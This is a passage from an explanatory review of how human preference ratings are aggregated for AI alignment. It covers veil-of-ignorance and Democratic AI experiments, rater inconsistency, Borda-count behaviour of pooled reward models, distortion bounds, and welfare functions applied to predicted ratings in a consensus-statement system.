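Many participants may have judged the quality of the text rather than its effects. Hitzig and colleagues used a language model and human reviewers to reduce participants' criteria to about four per question. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the criteria were evidence from real trials, thorough pros and cons, a discussion of work incentives, and no suggestion that poorer people are lazy. None of the four indicates how to weigh the welfare of the poorest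 against total welfare, even though a basic income affects who gets what.

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science graduate students ranked answers from the same dataset, and one complained about assumptions "baked into" the answers. OpenAI acknowledges the related limitation that participants judged differences in behaviour in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles.

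To learn δ from such ratings, a researcher would have to tell raters what each affected person would receive under each answer. Two experiments with AI systems came closer, because the AI's behaviour determined how much participants earned.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel asked what principles people behind a veil of ignorance would choose for AI, and suggested that they might want it to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this idea in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023).

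Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees, and expected a bonus for every tree in their own harvest. Some fields had far more trees than others. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when adding to the harvest. Under the maximisation principle it collected as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the richest fields, while under the prioritarian principle it helped the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others learned it only afterwards.

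The odds ratios in the table compare how often the two groups chose the prioritarian principle. A ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil chose it more often.

| Study | What was different | Participants | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, described in text and charts | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game with an avatar | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
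| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates. If half of the people who knew their field had chosen the prioritarian principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 percent of those behind the veil chose it. Overall, a majority of people behind the veil told the assistant to help the least advantaged.

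This does not translate into a value of δ, because a person behind the veil is still a stakeholder. With an equal chance of each field, their expected payoff is a quarter of the group total, so self-interest adds to the weight on the total. Someone who maximises V and is indifferent to risk chooses the prioritarian principle if

λδ · (gain in lowest payoff) > [(1 − λ)/4 + λ(1 − δ)] · (loss in total)

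A person with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5 and a person with λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.55 both require the gain to be at least 1.5 times the loss, so they would make the same choice whatever the payoffs. A selfish wish for insurance could also lead people to choose the prioritarian principle, as in other veil-of-ignorance experiments.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness influenced choices behind the veil more than attitudes to risk did. In study 1, mentioning fairness when explaining the choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in these choices, compared with 6.5 percent for attitude to risk and at most 2.5 percent for political orientation. But people explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally describe the choice as fair.

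Two of the smaller studies also complicate this interpretation. In study 5, the veil made participants mention fairness more often but did not significantly change their choices. In study 4, it changed participants' choices even though they knew that no one else could benefit. Concern for other people's payoffs cannot explain the study 4 result, but insurance or a habit of choosing whatever looks fair could.

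Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some participants had chosen the prioritarian principle and benefited from it, but would now gain more from maximisation. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. The veil made little difference among participants who had chosen maximisation and would now gain from the prioritarian principle. Of that group, 29 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 33 percent of those who had known their position. The extra round was hypothetical, so nobody gave up money by keeping their principle.

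### A redistribution policy trained on votes

Participants in the tree game could choose only between two principles. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had an AI system search for a policy that people would vote for. In their investment game, one player in a group of four received 10 coins each round, and the other three received equal amounts of 10 or fewer. Players could keep their coins or pay them into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a redistribution policy returned it to them. They played ten rounds under each of two policies, then voted for the one to use in a final set of rounds.

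Koster and colleagues compared the AI's policy with three standard ones. The table shows what each policy would pay out if the richer player contributed 5 of their 10 coins and the other players each contributed their full 2. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Policy | Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
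| Libertarian | 1.6 times own contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers used data from earlier games to build simulated players who contributed and voted much as people did. They then used reinforcement learning to train the AI's policy to win as many simulated votes as possible. In games with new human players, the AI won 66 percent of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian policy, 61 percent of 740 against the libertarian policy and 55 percent of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian policy. It also won 62 percent against human referees who had trained for the task and earned money for each vote. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, however, it received 47 percent against the liberal egalitarian policy, which is not reliably different from an even split.

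Like the liberal egalitarian policy, the winning policy rewarded people based on the fraction of their coins they contributed. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs.

Maximising W would divide the fund quite differently. Once the players have contributed, the total is fixed, so for any δ above 0, W is highest when the lowest final amount is as large as possible. In the example, all four players would end with about 5.7 coins, counting the coins the richer player had kept. W gives no extra weight to players who contributed more.

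Such a division would also affect later contributions. Koster and colleagues trained another policy with simulated players who pursued only their own returns. When endowments were unequal, this policy paid mainly the poorer players. In games with people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. Across all endowments, 57 percent of human voters preferred the original policy to this one. A designer who wants to maximise W over the whole game would have to predict such reactions.

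The votes are weak evidence about anyone's view of justice, because the voters had a stake in the outcome. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their own payout relative to their endowment, and the researchers built the simulated voters on this rule. One extra coin is half the endowment of a player with 2 coins but a tenth of the endowment of a player with 10. Starting from a tie, that coin raises the chance of voting for the policy from 50 percent to about 67 percent for the poorer player and about 53 percent for the richer one. Training a policy to win such votes therefore pushes it strongly towards favouring poorer players, even if nobody cares about equality. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a majority could use the method at a minority's expense.

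The most popular policy also depends on the starting conditions. According to *Deep mechanism design*, a later account of the game, repaying players in proportion to their contributions is best for everyone when they all start with the same amount and understand the rules. When players start with unequal amounts, the same rule increases inequality and the poorer majority dislikes it. A person who wants only a good return could therefore vote for different policies in the two cases without changing their values.

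### Ratings without a settled preference

All these interpretations assume that raters have preferences to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue, especially when questions involve values. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

They looked for similar instability in two datasets used in research on human feedback. In the first, which contains people's scores for chatbot replies, one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the second, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across 281 comparisons between prompts with equivalent meanings,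 ratings by the same person differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

| Response | What happens | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
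| Measurement artefact | The task fails, for example because the rater misreads it | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Use it for training |

They applied these categories to 44 cases in which one person had given the same reply very different scores, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes.

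In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

That figure shows how much a label can depend on who is in the pool, but not that the new labels are better. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close majorities. A person who rates nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent because their scores have little room to vary. This may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

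They do not conclude that developers should abandon human ratings. They expect most people's preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better than another. A person who chooses the same answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that may still be worth learning, if the variation does not come from something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

Judgements about values also help predict which answers people prefer. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank new answers to 140 of the CoVal questions. Both newcomers and returning participants preferred the answer that better met the original participants' criteria in slightly more than 60 percent of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everybody's rankings, the criteria predicted the order of about 75 percent of pairs. Random responses could not produce this result,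 but it is not evidence of any particular welfare criterion, since people may agree mainly about tone and balance.

When the payoffs are known, researchers can check a spectator's answers for consistency without asking the same question twice. In the Barcelona spectator games, choosing payoffs of 400 each over 750 and 375 implied a δ above 0.929, while choosing 1,200 and 0 over 400 each implied a δ below 0.5. Someone who makes both choices is either answering carelessly or following a criterion other than W. Researchers could distinguish the two by repeating the questions in a different order and with different wording, because careless answers would tend to change and answers based on another stable criterion would not.

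A check of this kind cannot detect a rater who consistently understands the question in an unexpected way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. "Fair" could similarly mean that everyone gets the same or that everyone gets what they have earned. Researchers therefore also need to interview raters about how they understood the question.

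## Combining raters who weigh the criteria differently

Careful raters who understand a question the same way can still disagree about who should get what. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, which has no information about who made each choice. Fitting the model this way therefore weighs raters against one another by an implicit rule.

### What a pooled model learns

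*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences ratings but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's δ. The paper proves that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, which is the sum of an option's win shares against the other options. The proof assumes that developers have unlimited data, sample every pair equally often and let the model give each option any score.

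*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains why. Fitting adjusts each option's score until its predicted win shares add up to the same total as the win shares raters gave it. A higher score raises an option's predicted chance of beating each opponent, so the option with the higher score must also have the higher total.

Suppose the raters are spectators who compare divisions of money between two recipients. Division X gives each recipient 400, Y gives one 750 and the other 375, and Z gives one 1,200 and the other nothing. All the raters follow W without error, but they have different values of δ.

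| Share of raters | δ | W of X | W of Y | W of Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.1 | 760 | 1,050 | 1,080 | Z, Y, X |
| 30% | 0.8 | 480 | 525 | 240 | Y, X, Z |
| 55% | 0.95 | 420 | 412.5 | 60 | X, Y, Z |
| Average | 0.78 | 489 | 542 | 267 | Y, X, Z |

X wins 55 percent of its comparisons with Y and 85 percent of those with Z, so its Borda count is 1.40. Y wins 45 percent against X and 85 percent against Z, so its count is 1.30, and Z's is 0.30. X's fitted score is 0.16 higher than Y's, and Y's is 1.66 higher than Z's. A system trained to maximise the score would choose X, although Y has the highest average W.

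The raters who prefer X to Y do so by only 7.5 units, while the others prefer Y by 45 or 290 units. Comparisons don't record the size of these preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the Borda count amounts to replacing each rater's utility for an option with the option's percentile in that rater's ranking, then averaging the percentiles. A large difference in utility between two options therefore counts no more than a small one unless other options fall between them.

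The average is meaningful only if a unit of W counts the same for every rater, though the result in this example depends little on that assumption. If each type's worst division is scored 0 and its best 1, the averages are 0.80 for X, 0.97 for Y and 0.15 for Z. On the original scale, X would average higher than Y only if a unit counted about 14 times as much for the largest group as for the other two.

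*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for using the average on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with weights that the theorem does not specify.

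Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm of ignoring strength of preference with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. A pooled model learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. But the researchers also warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

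The fit does rank options by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, except with some unusual distributions. The example violates this condition because raters' values range from 60 to 1,080 for Z but only from 420 to 760 for X.

### Errors, extra options and dishonest answers

The result for X and Y also depends on raters making no mistakes. Suppose they follow a logit choice model with a precision of 0.015, about the size that Charness and Rabin estimated. The largest group then chooses X over Y only 53 percent of the time, because it values them almost equally, while the group with δ = 0.1 still chooses Y 99 percent of the time. Overall, raters choose Y 61 percent of the time, and the pooled model picks Y. It picks X only if the precision is above about 0.31, where the largest group chooses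 X at least 91 percent of the time. Errors help here because people make more of them when they care less about the choice, so the error rate indicates how strong their preferences are.

Developers can also change the winner by adding an irrelevant option. Suppose they add Y′, which gives the recipients 740 and 375. Every rater with a δ below 1 prefers Y to Y′, but including Y′ raises the Borda count of Y to 0.45 + 1.00 + 0.85 = 2.30, while X gets 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.85 = 1.95. Error-free raters would now lead the pooled model to pick Y, although no rater's preference between X and Y has changed. X still beats each of the other three divisions in a direct vote, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select an option that beats all others this way among the known defects of the Borda count.

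Near-duplicates are common in language model training because a model can word the same answer many ways. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) showed that adding near-duplicates can change the scores of unrelated answers. They proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. Their guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually from one answer to a similar one. The example does not meet this assumption, because its error-free raters all choose Y over the nearly identical Y′.

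Raters may also gain by lying. In the original example with three divisions, the raters with δ = 0.8 like Y best and Z least. If they all claimed to prefer Z to X, the Borda count of X would fall from 1.40 to 1.10 and Y would win with 1.30. Y would still win if just over a third of them lied.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about honesty, but for a model that decides each pair at random, with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. If people's utilities are linear in the model's features, and the questions in use have the same distribution as those in training, this has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as letting a randomly drawn rater settle each question. When raters make no errors, a false answer about X and Z can then only lower the liar's own expected welfare. The guarantee no longer holds once developers train the system to seek the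 highest score.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Improving the fitting method cannot always recover average utility, because two populations with different average utilities can produce the same comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a simple case with two options. Seventy percent of raters gain 1 unit of utility from option A compared with option B, and the other 30 percent lose M units. All raters follow a logit choice model with precision 1.

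| Population | Raters choosing A | Average gain from A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 4 | 51.7% | −0.5 |
| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 100 | 51.2% | −29.3 |
| Everybody gains 0.047 | 51.2% | 0.047 |

The last two populations give the same data to a developer who collects one comparison from each person, but option A does great harm in one and slight good in the other. Raters who lose 4 already choose B 98 percent of the time, and raters who lose 100 choose it almost every time, so the additional harm barely changes the percentages. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar result for error-free choices. They showed that no deterministic method can rank options by average utility in every population, however many comparisons it receives.

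Knowing the form of people's utility can overcome this problem. A rater who follows W, as in the Barcelona spectator games, prefers X to Y only if their δ is above 0.929, X to Z only if it is above 0.5, and Y to Z only if it is above 0.167. The three percentages in the earlier example therefore imply that 55 percent of raters have a δ above 0.929, 30 percent have one between 0.5 and 0.929, and 15 percent have one below 0.167. The average δ must then lie between 0.66 and 0.85. Because W is linear in δ, its average over raters depends only on their average δ. Y has the highest average W whenever the average δ is between 0.167 and 0.929, so it ranks first here.

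A developer could thus select Y from the same anonymous comparisons that lead the pooled model to select X. But this requires known payoffs, error-free raters who all follow W, and a common unit. A reward model that scores raw text cannot rely on any of these.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the consequences can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any system could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half the highest possible average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow a logit model with the same precision, β.

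If each person contributes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

In the proof, a small minority values one option at 1 and every other option at 0. The majority values that option at 0 and each of the others slightly above 0. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that each option in a comparison is chosen half the time, so a developer cannot tell which option the minority badly needs.

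Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of the standard method is at most D².

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (D) | Upper limit for the standard method (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, the standard method's worst case is at least about β, twice the best possible guarantee. These bounds come from contrived populations and may be far from typical. On the scale from 0 to 1, choosing X instead of Y in the example gives a ratio of only 1.21. How much the worst case should matter is debated, and the 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues is subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

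When there is a limit on how far the system may move from the starting model, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose that raters mostly compare options A and B with a third option, C, which the starting model hardly ever produces. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how each fares against C. A tiny minority that loves B can raise its score above A's, even though almost everyone else prefers A to B. Because the limit lets the trained system make little use of C, it has to choose between A and B using these misleading scores.

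Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by not using scores. It looks for a system whose answers raters prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other permitted system. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds D, with or without the limit on movement. In the example with three divisions, however, it also selects X, because X beats both others by majority vote.

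### Changing the fitting rule

Aouad and colleagues showed that the standard fit gives less influence to raters whose choices are nearly certain, at least when the differences between options follow a normal distribution. Their remedy, the sign estimator, picks scores that put as many of the compared pairs as possible in the order raters chose, regardless of the margin. If individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average, the majority in each pair prefers the option with the higher average utility, so the estimator recovers the correct order.

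The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was the language model GPT-4o-mini answering on the basis of a real person's replies to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers fitted a set of weights on text features to each person's judgements. They then compared the true average of these weights with the estimates from pooled choices. The standard method's estimate was 63 degrees away from the direction of the true average, where 90 degrees would mean no relation, and the sign estimator's was 41 degrees away. The share of pairs ordered differently from the true average fell from about 12 percent with the standard method to about 8 percent with the sign estimator.

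These gains did not require the simulated people's preferences to be exactly symmetric, which is encouraging. But the language models' answers may differ from one another less than those of the people they imitate, and Aouad and colleagues found a larger advantage when they artificially increased the disagreement. The method also does not help with the three divisions, where the values of δ are heavily skewed. Their median is 0.95 and their mean is 0.78, so the majority prefers X while the average favours Y.

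Another approach starts from axioms that a good voting rule should satisfy. The weakest is unanimity, which requires an option to score higher than another if everyone prefers it. The Bradley–Terry fit meets this requirement when each option's score can take any value. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that the fit can violate unanimity when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in some reward models. The same weights have to fit all comparisons at once, so weights that fit most of them well can still give the wrong order for a pair on which everyone agrees.

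Developers can get the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, by replacing each pair's votes with the majority verdict before they fit the model. Many developers already process labels this way because they regard minority votes as noise. Copeland ranks X first with two wins, ahead of Y with one. It would still choose X if Y′ were added, so it avoids that defect of the Borda count. However, it gives no extra weight to the 45 percent who care more about the choice between X and Y.

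### Learning about raters separately

Collecting more information from each rater can help where changing the fitting rule cannot. The percentages in the example (55, 85 and 85) would be the same if 40 percent of raters ranked the divisions X, Y, Z, 45 percent ranked them Y, X, Z, and 15 percent ranked them Z, X, Y. In that population, the raters who prefer Z to Y also prefer X to Y, whereas in the original population they prefer Y to X. A developer could tell the two populations apart by asking the same raters to compare both Z with Y and X with Y.

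Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, criticise relying on binary comparisons when raters differ. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, their results and related ones show that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify every type of rater and its share of the population, under certain assumptions about the form of utility. Asking raters to choose the best of three options, or recording how long they take to decide, can also add information.

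Once developers know the types, they can fit a separate reward model to each, using mixture methods like those economists apply to dictator games. This requires enough data from each person. In Aouad and colleagues' test, with five comparisons per rater, a model with two types improved on the standard method but did worse than the sign estimator, and models with three or five types did worse still.

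Separate models do not settle how to choose for everyone. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no group could do better without another doing worse. In the example, each of the three divisions is some group's favourite, so all three are Pareto-optimal. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* proposes a model that infers something about each user and adapts its answers accordingly. That works well for matters such as tone, but not for dividing a sum between two recipients, because the same division must apply to both.

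Siththaranjan and colleagues use disagreement as a warning sign by giving each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when hidden context matters. They tested this method on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. When they scored each answer by the pessimistic end of its range, the figure fell to 13 percent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. This scoring penalises answers that violate either standard, but it can also penalise an answer merely because people disagree about it.

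Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated separate preferences for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under both a pooled model and the model with the highest average utility, some of these people were worse off than if the system had chosen between answers at random. Requiring a minimum level of welfare for each person prevents this but lowers average utility, and a higher minimum lowers it further.

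### When the people affected do the rating

The raters so far had no stake in the result. Suppose instead that the N people who will receive the payoffs rate each outcome by V, that they share the same λ and δ, and that a designer adds up their ratings. Person i contributes (1 − λ) · xi + λ · W. The own-payoff terms add up to (1 − λ) times the group total, and W appears once for each person:

Sum of ratings = (1 − λ) · total + λN · W

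Everyone's self-interest enters once, but the same social concern enters N times. Since W is itself a mixture of the lowest payoff and the total, the sum ranks outcomes exactly as W would with a smaller δ:

Effective δ = δ · λN / (λN + 1 − λ)

| λ | N | Sum of ratings | Effective δ if people's own δ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 · total + 1 · W | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 · total + 50 · W | 0.79 |
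| 0.1 | 2 | 0.9 · total + 0.2 · W | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 · total + 10 · W | 0.73 |

Self-interest moves the result far towards the total-payoff criterion in a pair, but this effect almost disappears in a group of 100, even if each person gives social welfare only a tenth of the weight. This happens because W includes the group's total payoff. If people cared about the average payoff instead, each person's concern for any one other person would shrink as the group grew, and self-interest would keep its share of 1 − λ.

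Whether raters are recipients or spectators can change which option is selected. Two people with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 would both prefer X to Y if they were dividing money between strangers. If they are the recipients, the one who would get 750 under Y rates Y at 581 and X at 410, while the other rates Y at 394 and X at 410. Adding the ratings gives 975 for Y and 820 for X, which selects Y.

Summing ratings treats people less equally when they differ in λ. Suppose one person is selfish, with λ = 0, and another is an altruist who cares only about the total, with λ = 1 and δ = 0. Their ratings add up to twice the selfish person's payoff plus the altruist's, so a designer maximizing this sum would take almost 2 units from the altruist to give the selfish person 1. A larger group does not necessarily correct this. A lone altruist among 99 selfish people still counts half as much as each of them.

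### Whether concern for others should count

Several writers have argued for removing concerns about what other people get before adding up preferences. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Swimmers then benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. Dworkin considered this a form of double counting that denies people equal treatment.

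The unfairness can be large when many people share such preferences. If 50 friends each value a dollar for a popular person at 10 cents of their own, that person's dollar counts as 6 dollars in the sum, while a stranger's counts as 1. Hostility adds up in the same way. If each of 99 people would pay 2 cents to take a dollar from a rich neighbour, their combined $1.98 outweighs the neighbour's loss.

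Harsanyi excluded preferences based on envy, malice and similar motives from his utilitarian theory in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), and later argued for leaving out benevolent preferences about other people too. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin defended filtering preferences before they enter a social decision. One of his reasons was that people often wish they did not have some of their preferences, so ignoring those preferences can be a way of respecting the people who have them.

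The main reply is that concern for others is as real a preference as any other. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that each of Dworkin's non-swimmers has one preference, which is counted once and not twice, and that ignoring it would deny them equal treatment. A parent who would give up a meal for a child has lost something if the child goes hungry, and a calculation based only on the parent's own meals would leave out that loss.

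Dworkin's objection has less force against the Charness–Rabin function than against preferences based on friendship or hostility. W treats all recipients alike, so the concern that is counted more than once goes to whoever is worst off and to the total, regardless of who is popular. The penalty for altruists is still a problem, and a designer who wants to avoid it has good reason to count each person's own payoff once.

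However, if concern for others is removed by setting λ to 0, the sum of ratings is the total payoff, which is highest for Z. Z leaves one recipient with nothing, and 85 percent of the spectators ranked it last. Harsanyi could answer that money is worth more to a poor person, so a sum of well-measured utilities would already favour more equal divisions. But if payoffs are in money, or if a designer wants to give the worst off priority beyond this, the designer has to set that priority explicitly through δ.

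A spectator's rating reflects only concern for others, so filtering out that concern would leave nothing. A designer can still use spectators' ratings as advice about δ, and ask the people affected only what each outcome would be worth to them.

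## Applying a welfare function to people's predicted ratings

The people affected by a language model's answers can rarely say what each possible answer would be worth to them. Several research groups have therefore trained reward models to predict how each person would rate a text. They used these predictions as the payoffs in a welfare function, then looked for the text or model that scored highest. Their welfare functions were the average, the minimum (the maximin criterion) or something in between, usually a power mean, and none of the groups used the Charness–Rabin function.

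### A system that writes consensus statements

In an early example from DeepMind, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to write statements that people with different opinions could all endorse. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups of four or five, and asked them political questions such as whether to lower the speed limit.

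Each person in a group wrote a short opinion on a question. The language model was given the question and the opinions, and generated 16 candidate statements. A separate reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, from the question, the candidate and that person's opinion. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into one score, and the group saw the candidate with the highest score. Participants then rated statements for agreement and quality on scales from 1 to 7.

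The researchers ran two rounds of data collection and training. They trained the writing model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, and the reward model on the agreement ratings. They used the welfare function only to choose among the writing model's candidate statements, not to train the model, so they could change the function without retraining.

Bakker and colleagues used the power mean from earlier sections as their welfare function, applying it to predicted ratings instead of payoffs. They write it with an inequality-aversion parameter α = 1 − p. They call the function utilitarian at α = 0, where it equals the average rating, and Rawlsian when α is infinite, where it equals the lowest rating. At α = 1, it ranks statements by the product of their ratings.

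Most of their results are for the utilitarian version. Groups preferred its statements to those of the same language model without special training more than 70 percent of the time. Participants also compared the statements with opinions from other members of their group. They preferred their favourite of three generated statements to their favourite opinion 65 percent of the time, although the opinion writers had not been trying to find a consensus.

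The welfare function contributed less. On questions that divided a group, the full system produced a statement that everybody at least somewhat agreed with in 41 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the trained writing model when its statements were not selected by predicted welfare.

The system's output depended on who was in the group. When the researchers secretly left out one or two members' opinions, those members' agreement was about half a point lower on the 7-point scale, but their quality ratings hardly changed.

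### Changing α made no reliable difference

Bakker and colleagues also had groups rate statements selected by the average, the product or the minimum of their members' predicted ratings. If the choice of function mattered, statements selected for the highest predicted minimum should have had the highest actual minimum, and likewise for the other two. None of the functions had the expected advantage. The only statistically significant difference was that statements selected for their predicted average had a higher actual minimum than those selected for their predicted minimum.

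The researchers think this may be partly because the functions tend to select similar statements. Selecting for the average already raised the lowest rating in the group, which left little for the other functions to improve. The minimum is also more sensitive than the average to prediction errors and relies more heavily on comparisons between people's rating scales, and both weaknesses could contribute to the result.

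### The error in an estimated minimum

Suppose that several people would all give a statement the same rating, and that the errors in their predicted ratings are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The mean of the predictions is then correct on average, but the lowest prediction is too low on average, because it is the one with the most negative error.

For two people with errors e1 and e2, the lower error is

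min(e1, e2) = (e1 + e2)/2 − |e1 − e2|/2

The first term is zero on average. The difference e1 − e2 has a standard deviation of s√2, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The second term is therefore s/√π on average, so the expected minimum is 0.56s too low. The error grows with the size of the group:

| People | Average error of the lowest prediction | Standard deviation of the lowest prediction | Standard deviation of the average prediction |
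|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56s | 0.83s | 0.71s |
| 3 | −0.85s | 0.75s | 0.58s |
| 5 | −1.16s | 0.67s | 0.45s |
| 10 | −1.54s | 0.59s | 0.32s |

The error in the predicted minimum varies between candidates, so it can affect which one is chosen. It is largest when people agree and almost disappears when one person is clearly less satisfied than the others, because the lowest prediction then nearly always belongs to that person. Suppose s is 1 point, and two people would both rate statement A 5 but would rate statement B 4.6 and 7. A has the higher true minimum, but its predicted minimum averages 4.44, compared with 4.57 for B. Prediction errors therefore put statements that everyone supports equally at a disadvantage, which is a problem for a system that looks for consensus.

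Selecting the best of many candidates adds an error in the opposite direction, since the candidate with the highest score is likely to have predictions that are too high by chance. With five people and 16 equally good candidates, the two errors almost cancel. The winner's predicted minimum is only about 0.06s too low on average, so the score would look accurate even though the choice was random.

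Because the predicted minimum is noisier than the predicted average, selecting by it can also be a less reliable way to raise the actual minimum. Suppose all five people would rate one statement higher than another by exactly s, so that it has both the higher average and the higher minimum. Selecting by the predicted average picks that statement about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for the predicted minimum. When candidates differ mainly in how good they are for everybody, selecting by the predicted average can therefore produce a higher actual minimum, as it did in the DeepMind experiment.

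Adding the total to the criterion, as the Charness–Rabin function does, reduces the problem. With five people, giving equal weight to the minimum and the average halves the expected error to 0.58s and lowers the standard deviation from 0.67s to 0.51s, close to that of the average alone. These weights correspond to δ = 5/6 in the Charness–Rabin function, because it uses the total rather than the average.

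Another solution is to average the predictions within groups of similar people and then take the lowest group average. The expected error is −1.54s for ten people considered individually and −0.25s for two groups of five, because averaging reduces the errors before the comparison. However, a group's average can be high even when one of its members is dissatisfied.

These calculations assume that prediction errors are independent. If the reward model overrates long statements for everybody, this shared error does not lower the minimum relative to the other predictions, and averaging over people does not reduce it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average error of the minimum falls by about 30 percent, but the shared error remains.

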